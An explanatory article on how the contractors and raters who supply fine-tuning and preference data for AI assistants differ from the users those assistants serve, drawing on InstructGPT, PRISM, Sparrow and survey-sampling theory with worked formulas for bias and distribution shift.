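# Learning from demonstrators who differ systematically from the population a model should emulate

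## Demonstrators, users and the gap between them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini learn much of their behaviour from people their developers pay. Some of these people write sample answers for the assistant to imitate. Others compare the assistant's answers and mark the better one. These workers are seldom the people who will use the finished product, and they may differ from those users in what they know, how they write and what they find offensive. The model picks up these differences from the data they produce. Pollsters faced the same problem long before AI developers did, and some of the remedies come from polling.

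A case from December 2024 shows how much raters and users can differ. Google was paying contractors at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company, to assess Gemini's answers for truthfulness and other qualities. A contractor with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology until GlobalLogic passed on a new rule from Google that ended such skipping, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. A patient might use a cardiology answer to decide whether to call a doctor, even though the contractor who graded it might not know what a beta blocker is.

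Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* includes Google's reply. The company wanted raters to grade only the parts they understood, and a layperson can judge whether an answer is well laid out. Google also said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that it used them in aggregate to measure how well its systems worked.

In other projects the judgements go straight into training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having about 40 contractors write and rank answers to prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to work out what each customer wanted from the text alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong.

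### Learning from written answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pre-training, the model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

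Supervised fine-tuning comes next. A contractor reads a prompt and writes the answer that the model ought to give. Such an answer is a demonstration. Training runs through it token by token, and at each step adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token the contractor actually wrote becomes a little more probable. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

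loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a token. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.3, so tokens with low probability cause the largest changes.

The loss doesn't measure whether the answer was good or whether someone else would have written it differently. The model learns to imitate the contractor's spelling, favourite phrases and habit of hedging in the same way as the facts. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors.

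### Learning from comparisons

Good answers take time to write. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Developers therefore also collect preference data, records of which output a person judged better. The people who make these judgements are called raters, though many papers call them "annotators" or "labelers".

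For InstructGPT, a rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. As Lambert points out, a preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and all the answers may be wrong.

To turn wins into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

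The score of answer a is r(a). Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each item has a positive strength p and a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the top and bottom by e^r(a) gives the sigmoid. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

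The formula can also be inverted to get the score gap from the share of judgements. If 73% of judgements favour a, then r(a) − r(b) is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The score gap in effect summarises how a particular set of people voted.

Raters can't judge every possible answer, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgments. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. For each pair of answers in the data, training lowers −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 and training changes the parameters more. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

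Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a brake, this process tends to find odd texts that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that fine-tuning produced. Training maximises the average of

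r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where y is now a whole answer, π_ref is the earlier model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same goal with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, exploited a mapping between a model's probabilities and the scores it would be best for. Lambert goes through the algebra. The ideal solution to the RLHF problem makes π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share that term, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves a loss in the assistant's own probabilities:

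−log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Training on this loss widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, relative to where the model started. Reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in several controlled comparisons, but Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

In their standard forms, RLHF and DPO both model people's judgements with a score r(x, y) that depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, so neither accounts for who made each judgement.

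### Random error and systematic difference

Survey researchers begin by naming a target population, the people they want to draw conclusions about. For an AI model, the target population is the people whose behaviour or preferences the model is meant to reflect. The source population is the people who supply the demonstrations or judgements.

Suppose that 73% of the source population prefers answer a to answer b, while only 40% of the target population does. A developer who collects 100 independent judgements will find a share near 73%, typically off by about four points. With 10,000 judgements the typical miss is under half a point. This is random error, and a larger budget shrinks it. The distance between 73 and 40 stays where it was. The score gap settles near +1, although the target population's own votes would put it at −0.4, so the developer ends up more and more certain of the wrong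 winner. If s and t are the source and target shares and n is the number of judgements, then

average squared error = (s − t)² + s(1 − s)/n

and n appears only in the last term.

Survey researchers have their own names for these parts. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for research on online behaviour, divides sampling error into sampling variance, which is random, and sampling bias, which is systematic. It also describes coverage error, which exists before anyone answers a question and arises when the list from which researchers draw their sample does not match the target population. The textbook example, also used in *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine received more than two million replies but predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election because its lists did not match the voters.

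Ouyang and colleagues hired extra raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. They also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the remaining group. The models predicted that group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training set. These results are good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the extra raters came from the same vendors and the five groups came from a single team, so neither comparison could reveal a preference that the whole workforce shared and the customers did not.

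Systematic error can also come from how an individual rater responds to a question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines raters who answer inconsistently. In its analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were pure noise, removing these raters should have left average ratings roughly unchanged. Chance would produce some reversals where votes were close and raters few, but it less easily explains a 13-point shift in the mean. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much of current practice treats artefacts of the questioning as human values. Inconsistent raters may also hold different opinions from the rest, in which case removing them changes the make-up of the pool as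 well as its quality.

### What the raters are there to do

The arithmetic above needs a value for t, which requires choosing a target. Ouyang and colleagues list several candidates for InstructGPT: the raters, the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a chat room, the customers who sent the prompts, and the customers' users. These groups can want incompatible things. For example, a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on a platform when those people don't want to. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the raters, the researchers or the customers are the right source of preferences.

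The philosopher Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how raters should be recruited and checked depends on which of three roles they have. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement, deciding cases as the designers would have done because the designers cannot decide every case themselves. The designers can overrule these raters freely. Raters may instead supply *evidence* about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community thinks. This evidence gives the designers a reason to change their own minds. Or raters may hold *authority*, which means they have some right to settle how the system behaves because of whom they represent.

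| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to check their labels | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgements | Comparison with the designers' own answers; agreement among raters | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Agreement among raters | Only if relevant knowledge or experience is missing |
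| Evidence about a community's views | A proportional sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | Neither of these checks fits | Yes, unless the raters are such judges |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these checks fits | Yes, it removes the basis of their authority |

The top row has a "No" because, if the designers are the target, raters who resemble them are the right people to use. Coyne calls worries about representation misplaced in this case. InstructGPT largely fits this description. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But Coyne adds that designers may themselves want the model to follow the public's sense of what is harmful. Carrying out that wish faithfully requires raters who know the public, so representation matters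 again. OpenAI seems to have wanted something similar, since its screening also looked for people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

The two kinds of evidence call for opposite approaches to recruitment. Two of Coyne's examples are the correct dosage of a medicine and whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. A pool of pharmacists from one city would be good for the dosage question. If each pharmacist judges the answer correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority answer among five will be right 94% of the time, which illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem. The pharmacists' politics and tastes in music don't affect the result, and a rater who disagrees with the other four has probably made a mistake.

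If the same five pharmacists are asked about the song lyrics instead, a four-to-one vote that the words are harmless shows only what pharmacists in that city think. Asking another five hundred pharmacists would make the estimate of pharmacists' opinion more precise. A developer who wants to know the community's standard needs a sample of the community, and should keep the percentages. If 55% of people find a lyric harmless and 45% find it offensive, the developer needs to know that split, and a majority vote discards it.

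A perfectly representative sample of the public would be suitable for judging the lyrics but not the medicine. If each member judges the dosage correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and larger panels do worse. Lay raters may also share a bias. In the philosophical article *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) warn that evaluators may prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions, and that the model may then learn to give misleadingly simple ones.

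However, credentials are not enough to settle every factual question. Whether an output will harm someone may be partly a matter of fact, and the people it could harm often foresee the harm when outsiders do not. For such questions, Coyne asks for diversity, meaning a wide range of experience, rather than proportional representation. A group that makes up 1% of the public may need to make up far more than 1% of the raters. González Barman and colleagues give a parallel from primatology, where accounts of social hierarchy centred on male animals until more women entered the field and noticed what the female animals were doing. They also argue that individual raters do not have to be balanced, since balance can come from the contrast between people with definite, differing views.

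Demonstrators must meet the strictest conditions when their choices are meant to carry authority. A lone contractor has no standing to decide how an assistant should handle a political dispute. Coyne thinks a group can gain some standing if it is selected randomly or representatively and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions, and compares such a group to a small legislature. One objection is that the developer still writes the questions, chooses the counting rule and pays the wages. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison holds only if the developer doesn't interfere either, and Coyne admits that developers seldom agree to this explicitly. A company that advertises its raters as the voice of the public but removes those who disagree with its staff keeps control while appearing to hand over responsibility.

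Checks on rater quality can do the same damage unintentionally. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a study of how raters' social positions enter their labels, points out that training pipelines enforce agreement because their loss functions assume a single target. That assumption is sound for questions about dosages, but for judgments about lyrics it turns a minority view into an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which treats such disagreement as a real expression of differing values, warns that once developers have merged the labels, training rewards a decisive answer equally whether the raters nearly all agreed or split evenly.

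Instructions often leave raters unsure what they are being asked to judge. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but "harmless" could mean harmless by company policy, by community standards or by the rater's own standards. Coyne suspects that these different interpretations partly explain why raters in this field so often disagree. Raters for a large multi-country dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had clearer instructions, which were to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests. That wording suits a study of what people want, but it would work poorly for a task like checking a prescription.

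Coyne advises splitting the work by question, with a separate pool and instructions for each. In the Gemini case, this would mean separating a layperson's verdict on the formatting of a cardiology answer from any verdict on its medical content. Some questions that look single also need splitting. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would have representatives of the public decide whether an assistant should state the answer or decline to discuss it. Separate pools cost more, and someone must still decide how to weigh conflicting verdicts. Coyne leaves open whether that should be the designers, people with relevant knowledge or representatives of the public.

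## Who supplies the data

After choosing a target population, a developer still has to hire people to judge answers, and every hiring decision excludes someone. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes its recruitment in enough detail to show how this happens. The team wanted feedback on language models from people around the world, and hired 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. They paid £9 an hour and required participants to be fluent in English.

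About 112,000 workers on Prolific met the language requirement. About 68% of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, which together have about 5% of the world's population. Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance by opening a separate study in each country where they found eligible workers and limiting the places in the busiest ones. Even so, nobody in the sample lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, six of the world's seven most populous countries. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. A larger budget would not have helped much, since Prolific apparently had no eligible workers in the missing countries.

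Other platforms leave out different people. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed them, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. PRISM has no participants living in either country.

Language narrows the pool further, as at least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, though some contractors used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. Skipping keeps uninformed judgements out of the data but also removes the prompts, so specialised questions and less common languages appear less often in training than in actual use.

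Cost also limits how many people judge each answer, which is why only one contractor judged most InstructGPT comparisons. When contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every comparison divided the contractors in the same proportions, 73% agreement would mean a split of roughly 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A single label isn't enough to tell whether the contractor was in the majority or the minority.

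### Screening for agreement

Developers then choose among the applicants. In an early OpenAI project on summarising text, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They defined a good summary as one they judged good, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. The raters came from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, another labelling firm. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking how often the raters agreed with them. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73%, a difference within the margin of error. Coyne would call this extension, and the project succeeded by that standard.

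Ouyang and colleagues selected applicants partly by how closely they agreed with the researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared these decisions with their own. Applicants also answered some delicate prompts, and the researchers marked their answers out of seven. Finally, applicants named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI used this last question to look for a varied team because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

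A test like this can considerably change the makeup of a pool. Suppose that half the applicants would agree with the researchers on 80% of items in the long run and the other half on 70%, perhaps because they grew up with different ideas about rude language. On a 100-item test with a strict pass mark of 75, which is harsher than OpenAI's own cut-off, about 91% of the first group would pass and 16% of the second. The first group would then make up about 85% of the team, although the two groups' agreement rates differed by only ten points.

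The extra raters had not taken the entrance test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened team. The test therefore seems to have had little effect on this comparison. But GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, so people with very different values could easily agree that InstructGPT was better. The two groups might have judged an offensive joke quite differently.

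### The job and the missing context

People paid to judge answers also have a client to satisfy. Ouyang and colleagues say that the paid setting, the instructions and the people who gave those instructions all influenced their contractors' preferences. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could prefer different answers at the two stages without any change of opinion.

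Paid participants may also choose responses that make the work more entertaining. In PRISM, each participant continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some people deliberately chose a worse model because an offensive one was more interesting to talk to. Someone using a chatbot to write a job application has less reason to do that.

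Contractors also lack information that the user has. InstructGPT's contractors saw a prompt without knowing where the answer would appear. They marked the intent of 7.9% of test prompts as unclear, a figure that excludes any prompts they confidently misread. OpenAI at first asked them whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. A toxic paragraph could do harm in a customer-service chat but help someone build a filter for toxic text. OpenAI therefore switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content.

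Contractors rather than customers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration data. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees.

### The pools that developers have described

Most of the published information about raters comes from a few projects between 2020 and 2022, including the two OpenAI projects and the early assistant that Bai and colleagues (2022) built at Anthropic. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documents, Anthropic mainly used American workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and picked the most prolific. It did not screen them for agreement, and it mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, in the hope of getting diverse data.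 Selecting the most prolific workers favours people who have many hours to spend on the platform.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant trained at DeepMind. Raters earned at least the local living wage, worked through a tutorial and answered questions to check that they had understood the task. In one task, a model wrote both the user's lines and the assistant's, and raters picked the best version of each.

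Kirk and colleagues compared the demographic surveys from these projects with their own:

| Project | People surveyed | Main countries | Women | White | University degree | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | US 60% | 62% | 43% | 85% | 0% |
| InstructGPT | 19 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | 42% | 32% | 89% | 0% |
| Bai and colleagues | 28 | US 100% | 46% | 68% | 71% | 0% |
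| Sparrow | 533 | UK 100% | 54% | 81% | 100% | 3% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23% | 48% | 65% | 59% | 7% |

The percentages are imprecise because only 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered the voluntary survey. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Later authors have also misread some of the figures. Kirk and colleagues list the contractors' nationalities as countries of residence. Chalkidis places 53% of the contractors in Southeast Asia, but that figure is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so contractors from Bangladesh and India may have ticked the nearest option.

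A headcount also doesn't show how much each person contributed. The 28 people in the Anthropic row supplied more than 80% of that project's feedback, so their shared habits could matter more than expected from the size of the dataset.

### Less disclosure, more professionals

Developers have since become much less forthcoming. Chalkidis graded how fully the public documents for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in versions up to mid-2025, covered ten questions. Only the documents for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama gave detailed accounts. OpenAI published nothing further about hiring raters for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 4 mention "several data work platforms" that manage the workers. Meta described language and judgement tests for people who worked on Llama 2, but gave no numbers or demographics. Google wrote that it considered diversity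 for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these included preference data. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contain nothing about selecting raters.

Commercial secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis gives more weight to others: developers now write mostly about new capabilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly train on data that AI models generate. Meta said that models generated most of the data for the later stages of Llama 3's training. Raters may still influence such data, because the models that generate it may have learned from human judgements.

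AI companies' demand for data has raised the sales of startups that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. One of these startups, Handshake, began as a job site for college graduates. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its gross annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion by 2026, up from at most $10 million a year earlier. These figures don't show what share of all judgements now comes from professionals.

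Hiring by qualification is a clear improvement for questions of fact, such as the right dose of a drug. But a cardiologist may find an answer clear when a patient would need the word "anticoagulant" explained, and the patient may mainly want to know whether to call someone tonight. Such hiring also makes the pool more educated and probably richer, and the raters in the table already had more degrees than the general public. If a developer uses the cardiologist's overall preference to set the assistant's tone, length and caution as well as its medical content, the model may become more accurate but less suited to its users. Splitting the work by question, as Coyne advises, would avoid some of this mismatch.

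### Judging answers to one's own questions

Kirk and colleagues changed the rater's task as well as the recruitment. PRISM participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a model should behave. Then they held up to six conversations on subjects they chose: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what made an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant.

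The American and British participants came from samples that Prolific had matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues used these samples to simulate a developer who lets a small group choose one model for a whole country. They drew random groups of between 10 and 100 people, found the model that each group rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people liked less. In the US, groups of 100 men chose models that were worse for the whole sample than those chosen by groups of 100 drawn from everyone.

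The choices made by groups of 100 white Americans suited the sample as a whole slightly better than those made by representative groups, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the all-white groups an improvement. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared among the opening answers.

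These results depend on the models available in late 2023, and participants rated different models on different subjects. Rankings from groups of 100 were also noisy. The simulation is still useful because, unlike a table of demographics, it measures how much a narrow pool disadvantages the people outside it.

### Paid raters, visitors and onlookers

People can also judge differently because they have a different reason for judging. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find what raters reward without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, the method turns both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four per pair. A language model then describes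 each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on the pairs where it is strongest. Movva and colleagues discard descriptions that fail to predict the feature in new pairs.

The last step estimates how each feature affects the choice:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in a relative to b, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. A positive β means that raters tend to prefer the feature when answers are equally long. The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

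Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They concentrated on five:

- LMArena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and vote between two models' answers
- Reddit, where readers vote on replies to other people's posts
- HH-RLHF, the data that Anthropic released from the Bai project
- PRISM
- Community Alignment, the multi-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*

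The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the preference data for an open model called Tulu 3.

To compare the groups directly, a language model checked 10,000 pairs of answers from each of the five datasets for the same features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

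The largest conflict was over refusals. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Both groups wrote their own prompts, and some people in each asked for harmful things. The difference may come largely from Anthropic's instructions to its workers, who were told to provoke harmful answers and point out the more harmful of the two, whereas an LMArena visitor who asks for something forbidden probably wants to get it.

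A developer who trains on LMArena's votes therefore has to decide whether these visitors are the target population. Movva and colleagues decided that the visitors were not the target population on refusing unsafe requests. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which voters had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores barely changed.

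The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the contrasts between them don't reflect the raters alone. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to discuss their values, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models, some of which declined to discuss abortion or religion. Its data therefore show what people think of refusals. Community Alignment used a single model instructed to express diverse values, so its data show more about the content people prefer.

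Even a strong effect can be misleading. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The raters also disagreed even about layout. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

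### The author of a prompt and an outsider

A cleaner test of the rater's role would have the person who wrote a prompt and an outsider judge the same answers. The Sparrow project came close to this. Participants held 566 conversations in which they tried to make the model say something harmful, then judged whether they had succeeded. Two other raters also judged each conversation. In five cases, both outsiders saw harm but the participant did not. There may have been more such cases, because Glaese and colleagues were looking for kinds of harm that their specific rules had missed and did not report overall agreement. The participants were also testing the model rather than asking questions they needed answered.

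Another difficulty for outside contractors is that they cannot tell who asked a question when they see only its text. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked almost exactly the same question, "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people who typed matching prompts still differed in which answers they liked.

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had also summarised them. Outside raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, after adjusting for length. One poster, who was about to go on a date at the beach, wrote in his post that he was "a bit scared" and in his summary that he was "terrified". Raters were judging how faithfully each summary conveyed the post, so they could reasonably have marked "terrified" as an exaggeration, even if it was closer to how he felt. Stiennon and colleagues did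 not ask the posters which summaries they preferred.

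## What a model learns from the wrong population

If a model were flexible enough to fit any pattern in its training data and had unlimited data from a narrow pool of contractors, it would learn to reproduce the pool's average response to each prompt, because doing so minimizes the loss. This would happen even if users would respond differently.

### Why training recovers the source average

Take one prompt with two possible answers. A share p of the source population gives answer 1, and the model gives it with probability q. The average loss per demonstration is then

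loss = − p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. A model that gives answer 1 more often or less often than the contractors did has a higher loss, and training pushes it back towards their share.

With many possible answers, the average loss has two parts:

average loss = H(p_S) + KL(p_S ‖ π)

Here p_S is the distribution of answers in the source population. Its entropy, H(p_S), measures how varied those answers are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's distribution π is from p_S, and is zero only when they match. Training can reduce only the divergence, so with enough data a flexible model ends up matching p_S.

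Preference data behave similarly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) showed that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a divergence between the win rates in the data and those implied by the model's scores. Pairs that raters compared more often count for more. Training finds scores that reproduce the data's win rates exactly if such scores exist, and otherwise finds the closest fit.

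A model trained on demonstrators with different styles can reproduce the mix without blending the styles within a response. If 80% of contractors answer in bulleted lists and 20% in paragraphs, a model fine-tuned on their demonstrations will write a list about 80% of the time. Each answer stays in one style because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, which are already in that style.

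### Covariate shift, conditional shift and coverage

A dataset of prompts x and answers y depends on how often each prompt occurs, p(x), and on how people respond to it, p(y | x). The source population S and the target population T can differ in either respect:

- **Covariate shift:** p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x) for every x
- **Conditional shift:** p_S(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x) for some x
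- **Failure of coverage:** p_S(x) = 0 for some x where p_T(x) > 0

InstructGPT's contractors wrote most of the prompts in its demonstration data, and their prompts probably differed from customers' prompts. If contractors and customers would still have wanted the same answer to any prompt, the difference is covariate shift. A flexible model with enough data learns the right answers anyway, but a small model, or one with little data, will be most accurate on the prompts that contractors write, at the expense of those that customers send.

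Conditional shift is harder to correct with a larger model. If contractors find a joke offensive and customers don't, a model that fits the contractors' judgments perfectly is wrong for the customers. Training a larger model on more of the same data only makes it match the contractors' judgments more closely.

When the source data don't cover the target population's inputs, they don't determine the right answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general argument that two target populations can be consistent with identical source data and still need different predictions on inputs that matter to them, so no learner restricted to source data can guarantee a low error for both. For example, if no contractor saw a question in Swahili, the data cannot show whether Swahili speakers want a formal or a familiar tone. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*,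 make the same point about robots and vehicles. If a demonstrator's training and test situations never overlap, even infinitely many demonstrations do not determine what the demonstrator would do in the test situations.

Goel and colleagues respond by letting the learner stop. Their algorithm compares several policies (rules for choosing actions) that all fit the demonstrations, and acts only while they choose the same action. A car trained on dry roads, for example, would pull over in a blizzard. This helps when the situation is unfamiliar. Under conditional shift, though, the joke and the prompt are familiar, so policies that all fit the contractors' demonstrations can be expected to agree.

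A dataset can also leave out groups of people or kinds of answers. PRISM had no participants in India, so any opinion found only there is missing from its data. If no contractor writes the kind of answer that users want, a model that imitates the contractors perfectly won't write it either.

Sometimes the type of shift depends on what the developer records. Let g stand for the group a person belongs to. Then

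p(y | x) = Σ_g p(g | x) · p(y | x, g)

Suppose each group responds the same way in the source and the target, and only the sizes of the groups differ. This is covariate shift for a learner given both the prompt x and the group g, but conditional shift for a learner given only x, because the average response to the same prompt has changed.

### Two groups of raters

The numbers below show the effect of such a change in group sizes. Raters and users answer the same prompt, and everyone belongs to group A or group B.

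| Group | Share of raters | Share of users | Chance of preferring answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0.9 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 0.2 |

Among raters, answer 1 wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 of the judgements. Among users, it would win 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The model learns 0.76, although a small majority of users would prefer answer 2. Predicting 0.48 would raise the model's average loss on the raters' data from 0.55 to 0.71, so training moves its prediction away from the users' figure.

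Extra labels shrink only the random error. With 10,000 labels, each from a newly drawn rater, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 10,000), or about 0.004. The 95% interval is roughly 0.752 to 0.768, and 0.48 is more than 60 standard errors from 0.76.

The error of 0.28 is the product of two differences:

(0.8 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.28

Group A's share differs by 0.4 between raters and users, and the groups' responses differ by 0.7. The error in the average would disappear if either difference were zero, meaning that the raters had the same mix of groups as the users or that the groups agreed on the question. Giving B's labels more weight would correct the error in this example, but only if the developer knew who belonged to B.

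A standard error of 0.004 is also too low for a real team, in which the same people label many items. If 40 contractors drawn at random from the source population each supply 250 labels on questions like this one, the result depends heavily on how many of the 40 happen to belong to group A. This raises the standard error to about 0.044, ten times larger, but 0.48 is still far outside the interval.

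The same arithmetic applies to a rater's temporary condition, such as being tired or hurried. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), such effects behave like noise if they are independent and centre on a stable preference. But averaging does not remove the effect of a condition that is persistently common and pushes judgements in one direction. A team that always worked the last hours of a night shift might have this problem even if its members were perfectly representative of users.

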